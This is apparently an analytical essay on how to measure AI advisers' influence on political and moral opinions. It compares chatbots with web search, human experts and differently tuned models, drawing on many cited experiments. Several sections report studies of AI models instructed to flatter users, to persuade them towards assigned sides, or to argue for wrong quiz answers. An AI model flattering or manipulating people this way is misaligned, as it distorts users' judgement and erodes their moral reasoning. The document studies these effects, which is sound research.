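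The study still makes it unlikely that these chatbots misled people on subjects where search would have informed them, which was the popular fear. Adding terms for the difference between chatbot and search did not improve the statistical model's predictions. Any average difference, in either direction, was probably smaller than the effect of doing the research, but its exact size is unknown.

The answer key adds some noise because it treats the statement that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy as true. That figure is about right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole, so anyone who learned the distinction from either tool would have lost marks.

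### Chatbots with instructions to flatter or persuade

In a separate study with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues compared the standard GPT-4o with two other versions. This is a *tuned-model contrast*, a comparison between versions of a model that differ in training or instructions. One version received the user's opinions on the topic and instructions to be as sycophantic as possible. The other was instructed to persuade the user of one of two opposing sets of opinions, picked at random, using only accurate information and logical arguments.

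The researchers conclude that neither instruction changed participants' views beyond what the standard chatbot did. The extra effect on knowledge was 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12, and they report similar results for the other outcomes.

For opinions, this conclusion probably goes further than the analysis can support. Suppose the persuasive version moves every user 5 points towards whichever side it argues for, and it argues the progressive side to half of the users and the conservative side to the other half. The two shifts cancel, so the average change is zero. A measure that always counts movement from conservative to progressive will miss this persuasion completely, and the statistical model the paper describes has no term for the side the chatbot took.

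Flattery raises a similar difficulty, because it should push people further towards the opinions they already hold, which differ from person to person. The researchers also counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, but this misses people whose existing views harden. The levers experiments, which did find persuasion, scored each participant by how far they moved towards the AI's side.

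The result for knowledge does not have this problem, but it is less surprising. The persuasive version's instructions required it to stay accurate, so it was unlikely to spread false beliefs.

### Three arms, a voter guide and the news

An experiment with a chatbot arm, a search arm and an arm with no help can compare the chatbot with both alternatives in the same group of people. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two such experiments on nationally representative American samples, one about crime rates and one about vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned. They did not differ substantively from people who used Google in either respect, although the paper also reports that ChatGPT improved comprehension of the material compared with Google. This broadly matches the British results,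 in which the effect was clear compared with no help and small or absent compared with search. But the experiments measured learning, so we cannot tell from them whether opinions also changed.

A chatbot may add more when the alternative is harder to use. Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures, with the traditional voter guide. On questions answered deep in the guide, BallotBot users were 18% more accurate than the control group and 10% faster. On basic questions, which the opening of the guide answered, they were no more accurate. The control group could have found the deeper answers by reading further, so BallotBot probably helped by saving people that reading.

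*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* describes an experiment in which 922 people in the United States and India got political news through GPT-4o or Google News. The GPT-4o users reported larger gains in knowledge but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate information, particularly when the news came as a chat. A study that relied on self-reported learning would have favoured the chatbot.

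The results may differ from the British ones because of the sources involved. An accompanying audit of 592,008 articles found that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial news than Google News did. The chatbots in the British experiment mostly answered from what they had learned in training. "Chatbot against search" therefore covers several comparisons, depending on the chatbot, search tool and task the researchers choose.

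### AI summaries and Wikipedia

An AI produced a measurable shift in opinion when the baseline was an encyclopedia article. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had people read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that demanded more academic representation for ethnic minorities. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which had 1,912 participants. One group read the Wikipedia entries. The other three groups read summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request, with a liberal slant, or with a conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

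Participants then gave their opinions on labour strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the neutral AI summaries 3.57, a gap equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The liberal summaries moved readers of all political leanings in a liberal direction, while the conservative ones mainly moved readers who were already conservative.

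Dolan takes the gap between 3.47 and 3.57 as a sign that GPT-4o has an underlying liberal bias. But this gap compares one message with another, so attributing all of it to bias in the AI assumes that Wikipedia is neutral. A group that answered the questions without reading anything would have helped show where the shift came from.

There are a few likely reasons why this experiment found a shift and the British one did not. Shu and colleagues deliberately chose events that few people know about, and Karell told Dolan that famous ones such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have produced no effect. The British study covered immigration and Covid-19, which are among the most familiar political topics. The readers of the history summaries also received a fixed text, whereas the British participants chose what to look up and could stop when they had read enough. The interval in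 the British study was also wide enough that a small difference could have gone undetected.

According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell considers the effects modest but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but a single reading session is not evidence for it.

### The slant of the comparison source

Any slant in the comparison source skews the adviser's measured effect in the opposite direction. Suppose search results push people 10 points in a conservative direction and an even-handed adviser doesn't change their views. Compared with search, the adviser has an effect of 10 points in the progressive direction, and a critic who treats search as the standard will call this steering. An adviser with the same slant as the search results would show no effect.

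An AI adviser and web search quite likely share a slant, since developers train language models largely on text from the web, and chatbots that look things up use the same pages as everyone else. States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of how AI platforms answer voters' questions, found that Wikipedia alone supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links the platforms cited. If the web leans one way on a subject, a comparison with search leaves that slant out of the adviser's measured influence. That comparison is right for someone who wants to know what would change if the adviser disappeared, but it cannot show that the adviser is even-handed.

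Ranking is one of two further sources of slant in search. People mostly read the results near the top of the list, so whoever controls the order can influence opinion without publishing false pages. Researchers call this the search engine manipulation effect. It gives a search company some of the power over opinion that critics fear from an AI developer. An experiment that uses the company's search engine as its control arm will miss any influence that the search engine and the AI adviser have in common.

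Users' existing beliefs also affect what a search returns. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on topics such as nuclear energy, crime rates and caffeine. People's beliefs influenced the terms they searched for, the search engines returned similarly narrow results, and people changed their minds less as a result. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them might type "caffeine dangers" and read only about dangers. A small shift in a study's search group may therefore mean that people found what they expected to find, and should not be treated as the result of balanced reading. Chatbots can have the same problem, since some of the 21 studies used ChatGPT and an AI version of Bing.

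Reference works also have slants. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how Wikipedia's language editions describe contested events. A Romanian reader may find an event described as a heroic defence of independence, while a Turkish or Russian reader may find it described as a failed rebellion or a justified annexation. Every edition has a policy of neutrality, but local editors often draw on local historians, so the editions include different facts and rely on different authorities. An adviser could therefore have no effect when measured against one edition and a considerable effect when measured against another.

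### AI in the control arm

Luettgau and colleagues intended their search condition to be free of AI. They acknowledge that their experiment was not designed to test the AI-written summaries that most search engines now show, or newer chatbots that can search the web. Anyone who repeats the experiment today will have trouble keeping the search and chatbot conditions separate.

Suppose, for example, that reading ordinary search results moves people 4 points and a chatbot moves them 10, so the chatbot's effect relative to search is 6 points. The search engine then adds an AI summary that half of its users read, and those users now move 10 points instead of 4. The average in the search arm rises to 7, and the chatbot's measured effect falls to 3, although the chatbot has not changed. If everyone reads the summary, the measured effect falls to zero.

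Real AI summaries seem to affect what readers learn and think. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes an experiment in which everyone used Google, but some learned from the standard results and others from its AI Overview. Those who used the AI Overview gained shallower knowledge. For opinions, the closest evidence is the history experiment, where readers of AI summaries ended up slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. Summaries can also differ politically from the articles they condense. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries reduced political bias overall but sometimes gave neutral articles a slant. On abortion, 10% of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 4% right-leaning ones. These figures describe the summaries, so they do not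 show how much readers' views changed.

Encyclopedias are changing in the same way. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles from English Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, xAI's AI model. Many of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts, but a considerable number did not, and these were politically further to the right than the Wikipedia versions. A study that lets people consult any reference work may therefore be comparing one AI with another.

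The control arm can also change while a study is in progress. States United found that from about 2 February 2026, Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links for some queries, apparently more often for those about elections. Two experiments run a few weeks apart, or on different topics, could both report a comparison with "Google search" even though their participants saw quite different material. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the pages that participants saw. Better still, they can run separate arms for plain links, links with an AI summary, a chatbot and no help.

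Whether AI summaries in search results spoil the comparison depends on the study's purpose. A developer who wants to know what a new chatbot changes for people who already use Google should include the summaries in the baseline, because those people already see them. But if the purpose is to learn how AI in general affects public opinion, including them removes part of the effect being studied. If the same AI wrote the search results, the encyclopedia and the adviser's answers, the adviser's effect relative to search would be close to zero, however strongly that AI influenced everyone.

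### Moral questions

Some of the opinions measured in the British experiment were moral. Participants rated whether prisons should punish offenders or rehabilitate them, and whether justice for victims matters more than fairness to perpetrators. The researchers combined these ratings with views on economic growth and household matters such as heating systems. The small average difference between chatbot and search is therefore based partly on moral questions, but there is no separate result for them.

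Equal effects mean something different for moral opinions than for facts. On the factual statements, both tools moved people towards the answer key, so a chatbot that did as well as search was useful. The question of what prisons are for has no answer key, so equal effects there show only that the two tools moved people in a similar direction. Someone who believes that prisons exist to punish could still object to the chatbot's influence, even if Google would have changed people's minds just as much.

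Search is also a better substitute for an AI adviser on some moral questions than on others. Someone wondering whether eating meat is wrong can find many articles on the subject, but someone deciding whether to report a friend's drinking to the friend's employer will find general advice at best. An AI adviser can ask about the circumstances and respond to them, so the closest alternative for questions like the second is another person.

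## Comparing with a human expert

Someone deciding whether to report a friend's drinking might ask a doctor, a priest or an old teacher. People in these roles often change others' views, and society mostly accepts it. The case for using a human expert as the baseline rests on that acceptance. If a conversation with an AI adviser shifts people's views about as much as one with a good doctor or teacher would, the AI has no more influence than people already accept. A critic who objects to a 10-point shift from the AI would then have to explain why the same shift from a doctor is acceptable.

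People accept an expert's influence for reasons other than its size. Doctors, for example, can lose their licences or be sued by their patients. The subject also matters. Most patients are glad to have a doctor influence their decision about a blood pressure tablet, but would resent the same doctor having half as much influence on their view of an election. An AI's influence is therefore not acceptable merely because it is the same size as an expert's.

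### Debaters, canvassers and ordinary people

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with unusually skilled and well-paid humans. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three used the ten British policy stances and the non-political control chat described earlier. The researchers used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and instructed most of them to persuade by supplying information. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine.

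| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect relative to control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, a bonus for each conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
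| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same bonuses and prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As above, plus about 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten stances, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

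The AI systems beat every group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. But the elite debaters had nearly two thirds of the AI's effect relative to the control chat, so the AI's advantage over skilled humans was much smaller than its advantage over no persuasion.

The AI's lead shrank over time. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead.

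The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no effect of either kind of conversation on their donations.

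### An AI held to human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an arm in which the AI had to match a debater's message length and response time approximately.

The returning debaters also received a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from zero. The unrestricted AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with a lead over the uncoached debaters of 4.6 points when the AI results from the first three experiments are pooled and 6.0 in the first experiment alone. The slowed AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with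 a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This tie is more informative than the one between chatbots and web search, because both sides moved people by nearly 10 points and, given the interval, a difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

The unrestricted AI is probably more persuasive because it says more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

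A human baseline measured in a text chat is limited by how fast people type. People speak much faster than the debaters wrote, so a debater speaking in person could make more claims in the same 14 minutes, and the AI's lead might shrink. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether humans would do better or worse in speech.

The tie also shows that a developer might meet a human standard, such as the influence of a champion debater, just by making an AI slow and brief. That AI would still move people nearly 10 points towards whichever side it argued for, and its claims might be no more accurate. Someone who asked it about a medicine would also get less information. A limit on influence is therefore a crude safeguard against false or one-sided advice.

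### Questions with right answers

On a policy question, an AI adviser having a larger effect than a human could be good or bad. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) could tell the difference because they used a quiz. In their study, 888 people answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they argued for.

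People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows the accuracy of the others, with the difference from working alone in brackets.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. That 7.6-point lead combines good and bad influence, which can be separated by measuring accuracy. People were 4.4 points more accurate with Claude than with a human when the persuader argued for the truth, and 7.3 points less accurate when the persuader argued against it. Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because the two accuracy figures for human persuaders average 70.2%, the same as people scored alone.

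The human persuaders were paid online participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so they are a weaker baseline than a real expert. They also wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had an overall lead over the same humans that was too small to distinguish from zero.

Claude's advantage also declined during the quiz. At the start, people followed Claude more often than they followed the humans, by about 13 points, and the gap shrank by about a point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards. That is a healthy response, but it depends on being able to recognize the AI's errors. Someone who gets bad moral advice can't check it this way unless the advice also contains a factual mistake or strikes them as absurd.

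### Persuading is different from advising

The main objection to these comparisons is that the humans were told and paid to persuade, while an adviser's job is to inform. A good doctor mentions the reasons against the treatment they recommend, and a good teacher may decline to say which party they support. A champion debater is a suitable baseline for an AI that campaigns, but may be a poor one for an AI that someone consults about their own problem.

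The direction of this bias is unclear. Advisers who present both sides may move people less than debaters do. But the persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and a family doctor or longtime priest may move people more. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The researchers also assigned every persuader a stance or answer to argue for. These experiments can therefore show how far a human or an AI moves people, but not which way either would move them when giving its own advice, and much of the concern about AI advisers is about that direction.

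Some experiments do use professional moral advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They compared his published answers with answers by GPT-4, which was given one of his replies as a style example. In a pilot study, ordinary people, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful. When they had to choose without knowing the source, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time.

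The main experiment, with 642 people, tested how knowing the source affects people's views of advice. One group was asked in advance whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, and chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. Without labels, the figure was 53.7%. Part of the rise from 27.4% may be because the question changed from which source people would prefer to which answer was more useful.

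*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared an AI with Appiah. According to The Decoder, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his, but not more nuanced. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advises treating such findings with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

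All of these figures measure what people think of the advice. Someone can admire a column without changing their opinion, so equal ratings don't establish equal influence.

### The same advice under two names

Other researchers have measured moral judgements directly, but their "AI" and "human" advice differed only in the name attached to it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing the stranger. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, but some participants were told it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". Half of the versions left out the supporting argument.

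| Source named | Argument included | Say pushing is right after advice for it | Say pushing is right after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice clearly mattered. Krügel and colleagues found no statistical difference between ChatGPT and the adviser with the human-sounding label, but they tested advice for and against pushing separately. The gap between the results for the two kinds of advice was smaller for ChatGPT, both with an argument (43 points, compared with 57) and without one (54, compared with 59), so the human-sounding label may have had a modest advantage that these tests were not designed to find. Because the experiment had no control arm, it is impossible to tell how much of each gap came from the advice in favour and how much from the advice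 against.

The results for more ordinary dilemmas are similar. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people AI-written advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, and attributed it either to an AI or to a human philosopher. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy but changed their judgements just as much for the AI. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more but still adjusted their judgements towards an AI's advice. A survey of trust would therefore probably underestimate an AI's influence relative to a human's.

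These studies show that advice influences people almost as much when they learn that it came from a machine. They can't show whether an AI and an ethicist would influence people equally, because the ethicist might have given different advice. A better trial would collect answers to the same dilemmas from several practising advisers and from an AI, include a group that gets no advice, and measure all participants' views before and after. None of the experiments on moral advice described here does all of this.

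If an AI and a human expert had equal influence, that would not show whether the influence was good, either. Landes and colleagues distinguish changing one's mind because of an adviser's reasons from *deference*, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it. Many philosophers object to moral deference even to human experts, partly because it stops people from developing their own moral understanding. In a further experiment, Landes and colleagues found that an AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The trolley results also suggest that reasons made little difference.

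The evidence is mixed on whether people follow AI moral advice mainly by deferring to it, since *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's moral recommendations produced more conformity when they came with reasons, about as much as a human majority did. If people do mainly defer, a critic of deference will still object, even if they would have deferred to a priest just as readily.

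### Which expert?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the choice of individual persuader made little difference. Estimated effects were similar within each group, and the largest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. But those persuaders all argued for the same side, while experts who give their own opinions may push people in opposite directions.

In the invented example about duties to future people, the human expert and the AI adviser both left people at an average of 56. Suppose the expert's 56 is the average for two ethicists, one who leaves people at 70 and one at 42. The AI's effect is then −14 points relative to the first ethicist and +14 relative to the second. The AI matches "the expert" only because the researchers averaged two people who disagree.

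*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate medical ethics. The program learned from an ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. It needed a single definitive answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. It could only approximate what its trainer would say. A study that uses one columnist as its human expert has a similar limit, because a different columnist might have produced a different result.

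On factual questions, such as those in a quiz, researchers can choose the expert with the best record of making people's answers more accurate. No such record exists for the ethics of eating meat, and researchers can't choose by academic credentials alone when equally qualified ethicists disagree.

Researchers could average the positions of a panel of experts, but someone must decide who sits on it (as the organisers of deliberative polls must), and the average may be a position that no member holds. They could instead use the expert each participant would have asked. That gives the best estimate of what the AI changes for that person, but a churchgoer's priest and an atheist's philosophy tutor would then set different baselines for the same advice.

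It would often be more useful to report the AI's effect relative to each of several experts. If people advised by the AI end up within the range of outcomes the experts produce, its advice is at least not eccentric. If they end up outside that range, the developer should explain why, though the experts could still be wrong.

### One adviser for millions of people

The comparison with an expert usually concerns a single conversation. A priest may advise a few hundred people and a popular AI model many millions, so even if the two are equally influential in each conversation, they can have very different effects on public opinion.

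Suppose each adviser has a slant, the number of points by which they move people in one direction compared with an even-handed adviser. Across all the advisers in a profession, the slants average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. If N advisers each serve the same number of people, the typical size of their combined effect on the public average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the advisers' slants. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all advisers lean the same way by the same amount.

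If σ is 5 points, the combined effect of 1,000 independent advisers is typically about 0.16 points, because most of their slants cancel out. If everyone uses one AI model whose slant is no larger than a typical adviser's, N is 1 and the effect is typically 5 points. For any one person, the AI is no more slanted than the human they might have consulted, but its effect on the public average is about 30 times as large as the 1,000 advisers' combined effect.

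This exaggerates the difference, since human experts are not independent. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and clergy from the same scriptures. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 advisers would typically move the public average by 1.6 points, and the single model's effect would be about three times as large rather than 30 times. People also use several AI models, and one model may not advise everyone the same way. When researchers put the trolley question to ChatGPT in different words in December 2022, it sometimes advised sacrificing one person and sometimes advised against it. Although this inconsistency doesn't help the person asking, it cancels out across the public.

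Scale also changes who holds the influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a political contest had equal access to the best AI, the companies that build it could tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. Krügel and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers' power over moral judgements. No single debater or priest has comparable influence, though a large church or a national curriculum might.

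Cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones, and AI could advise people with moral problems, most of whom will never get an answer from a newspaper's ethicist. Whether the public ends up better informed depends, as Hackenburg and colleagues put it, on how AI persuasion "compares to what it displaces". In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

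A single widely used model is also easier to inspect and correct than a thousand human advisers. Outside researchers can put the same 500 questions to the model and compare its answers, and if they find a slant, its developer can change the model and test it again. Nobody can question every priest in a country this way and ask them all to correct a slant they share.

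## Comparing with a differently tuned model

A tuned-model contrast, which compares two versions of an AI model, is suited to holding an AI adviser's developer to account. Responsibility usually covers the difference between what someone did and what they could have done instead. The developer decided how to train and instruct the model, but not that people should wonder about wealth taxes or that a few minutes' thought often changes minds.

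Comparing two versions of one model also removes differences that complicate the other comparisons. An AI differs from a search engine in format and from a champion debater in typing speed, so a gap in their influence can have several causes. Two versions of one model use the same chat window and respond at the same speed. People in both arms spend a similar amount of time thinking about the subject and have similar grounds for guessing what the researchers expect. Any remaining gap is due to the tuning or to chance.

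Researchers have used three versions of this contrast. Comparing two models instructed to argue opposite sides of an issue shows how much people's views depend on the side the developer picks. Comparing a default model with an even-handed one shows how much slant the product has as sold. Comparing a *sycophantic* model, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, with one that doesn't shows what happens when people hear what they want to hear.

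### Opposed instructions

In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions leaned towards yes, and others had one that leaned towards no. Their texts and their answers to a later survey tended towards the assistant's side. A control group wrote without AI, so the researchers could estimate each assistant's effect separately. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that some studies of such assistants found an influence and others did not.

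Krügel and colleagues published a similar study of moral judgements in the same year. ChatGPT had given contradictory answers to the trolley question, and they showed each participant one of them. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice they saw. Like the team's later trolley experiment, this one did not include a group that received no advice.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report a larger test, built around the elections of 2024 and 2025. They had 2,306 Americans place themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Participants described the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the candidates. Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles used much the same design.

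Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI moved almost 4 points towards her. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI moved a little over 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about 10 points.

None of the three election experiments had an arm without AI. An effect could therefore be either a gap between the two AIs or a change from the starting view. Lin and colleagues give both for the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate, in percentage points:

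| Candidate | Gap between the two AIs | Change among people whose AI favoured the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The gaps are larger because the two AIs had opposite effects, so subtracting one result from the other adds the sizes of those effects. About one of the 3.1 points came from the pro-Trump chatbot, so the full figure overstates the effect of releasing a pro-Harris one.

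The figures for Pierre Poilievre come from an AI that was free to use facts. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, it raised his share by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. The same instruction made no clear difference to the influence of the AI arguing for Mark Carney. Comparisons like these let a developer attribute a change in influence to one particular instruction.

Two versions can also differ in ways that nobody intended. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, a referee notes that the pro-Trump AI was more prone to inaccuracies than the pro-Harris one, so the gap between them may partly reflect accuracy. Another referee asked whether readers might find the results mildly reassuring, given the flaws of cable news, social media posts and the political theories of friends and relatives. Comparing two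 campaigning chatbots cannot answer that question, because neither group of participants got its arguments from those sources.

A smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, did include a control AI, but only for people with extreme views. Those who began below 20 or above 80 on a 100-point scale talked either to an AI that argued against their position or to the control AI. Everyone else talked to an AI that argued for or against the proposal. It was sensible to give the control to people with extreme views, because extreme scores tend to move toward the middle when measured again, even without persuasion (regression to the mean). Smithsonian magazine reported effects of roughly 10 to 14 points, but again no group went without AI.

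Opposed instructions have an advantage on moral questions, which is that they can reveal error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the two arms end at averages A and B, and the average reflective conclusion is R. Random assignment makes R about the same in both arms, and wherever it lies,

max(|A − R|, |B − R|) ≥ |A − B| / 2

At least one arm must differ from R, the share of people who would approve after careful reflection, by at least half the gap between the arms. In the later trolley experiment, the groups that read ChatGPT's arguments for and against pushing the stranger ended 43 points apart, so at least one group was 21.5 points or more away from R. The calculation does not show which group that was. A small gap does not show that both arms are close to R, since both could be far from it on the same side.

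### Default and even-handed models

To judge a product already in use, a researcher would ideally compare the default model with a version instructed to be even-handed. Existing experiments mostly make other comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues compared the standard GPT-4o with sycophantic and persuasive versions, and Shu and colleagues compared summaries from a neutral request with deliberately slanted ones.

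Fisher and colleagues did use a model with neutral instructions, but they compared it with biased models rather than a default one. They randomly assigned 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, to a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about four obscure topics. Conservatives typically support two of them, covenant marriage (which makes divorce harder) and a foreign policy of acting alone, while liberals typically support the other two, laws that expand multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900 against wildlife and plant trafficking.

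The table shows each biased model's effect on the change in people's opinions, relative to the neutral model. The figures are in log odds, and a positive number means a more conservative change.

| Participants and topic | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative-backed topic | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| Republicans, conservative-backed topic | −0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) |
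| Democrats, liberal-backed topic | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Republicans, liberal-backed topic | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.42 |

On the liberal-backed topics, the conservative model multiplied the odds of a more conservative change by about four compared with the neutral model, while the liberal model seems to have had no effect. But users of the neutral model also moved in a liberal direction, whichever party they supported. Fisher and colleagues think this left the liberal model little room to move people further. Comparing users of the liberal model with their own starting views would have shown a shift that the comparison with the neutral model hides.

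It is unclear how much of that shift the chatbots caused. The first questionnaire let people answer that they did not know enough to say, but the second did not, so anyone who began undecided had to choose a side. Most people asked whether to keep a law against wildlife trafficking would probably choose the same side without a chatbot. The experiment had no group without AI to show how many would.

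In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the models in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but a clear difference in framing. The conservative model's replies, for instance, put more emphasis on security. A developer checking for slant should therefore look at which considerations a model raises as well as which persuasion techniques it uses.

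Participants also shaped these conversations. Some argued with a model that contradicted their politics, while those whose model shared their politics generally agreed with it.

### Sycophantic and critical models

A sycophantic model takes the user's side, whatever it is. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied its effects on personal quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

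In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The users had ruled against the poster in every case. Participants read an AI-written reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the users. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

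| Experiment | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the named source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

None of these experiments had an arm without AI. Even the participants who believed a person had written the reply were reading AI-written text. Participants also gave their ratings only after the reply or conversation, so there is no starting view to compare them with.

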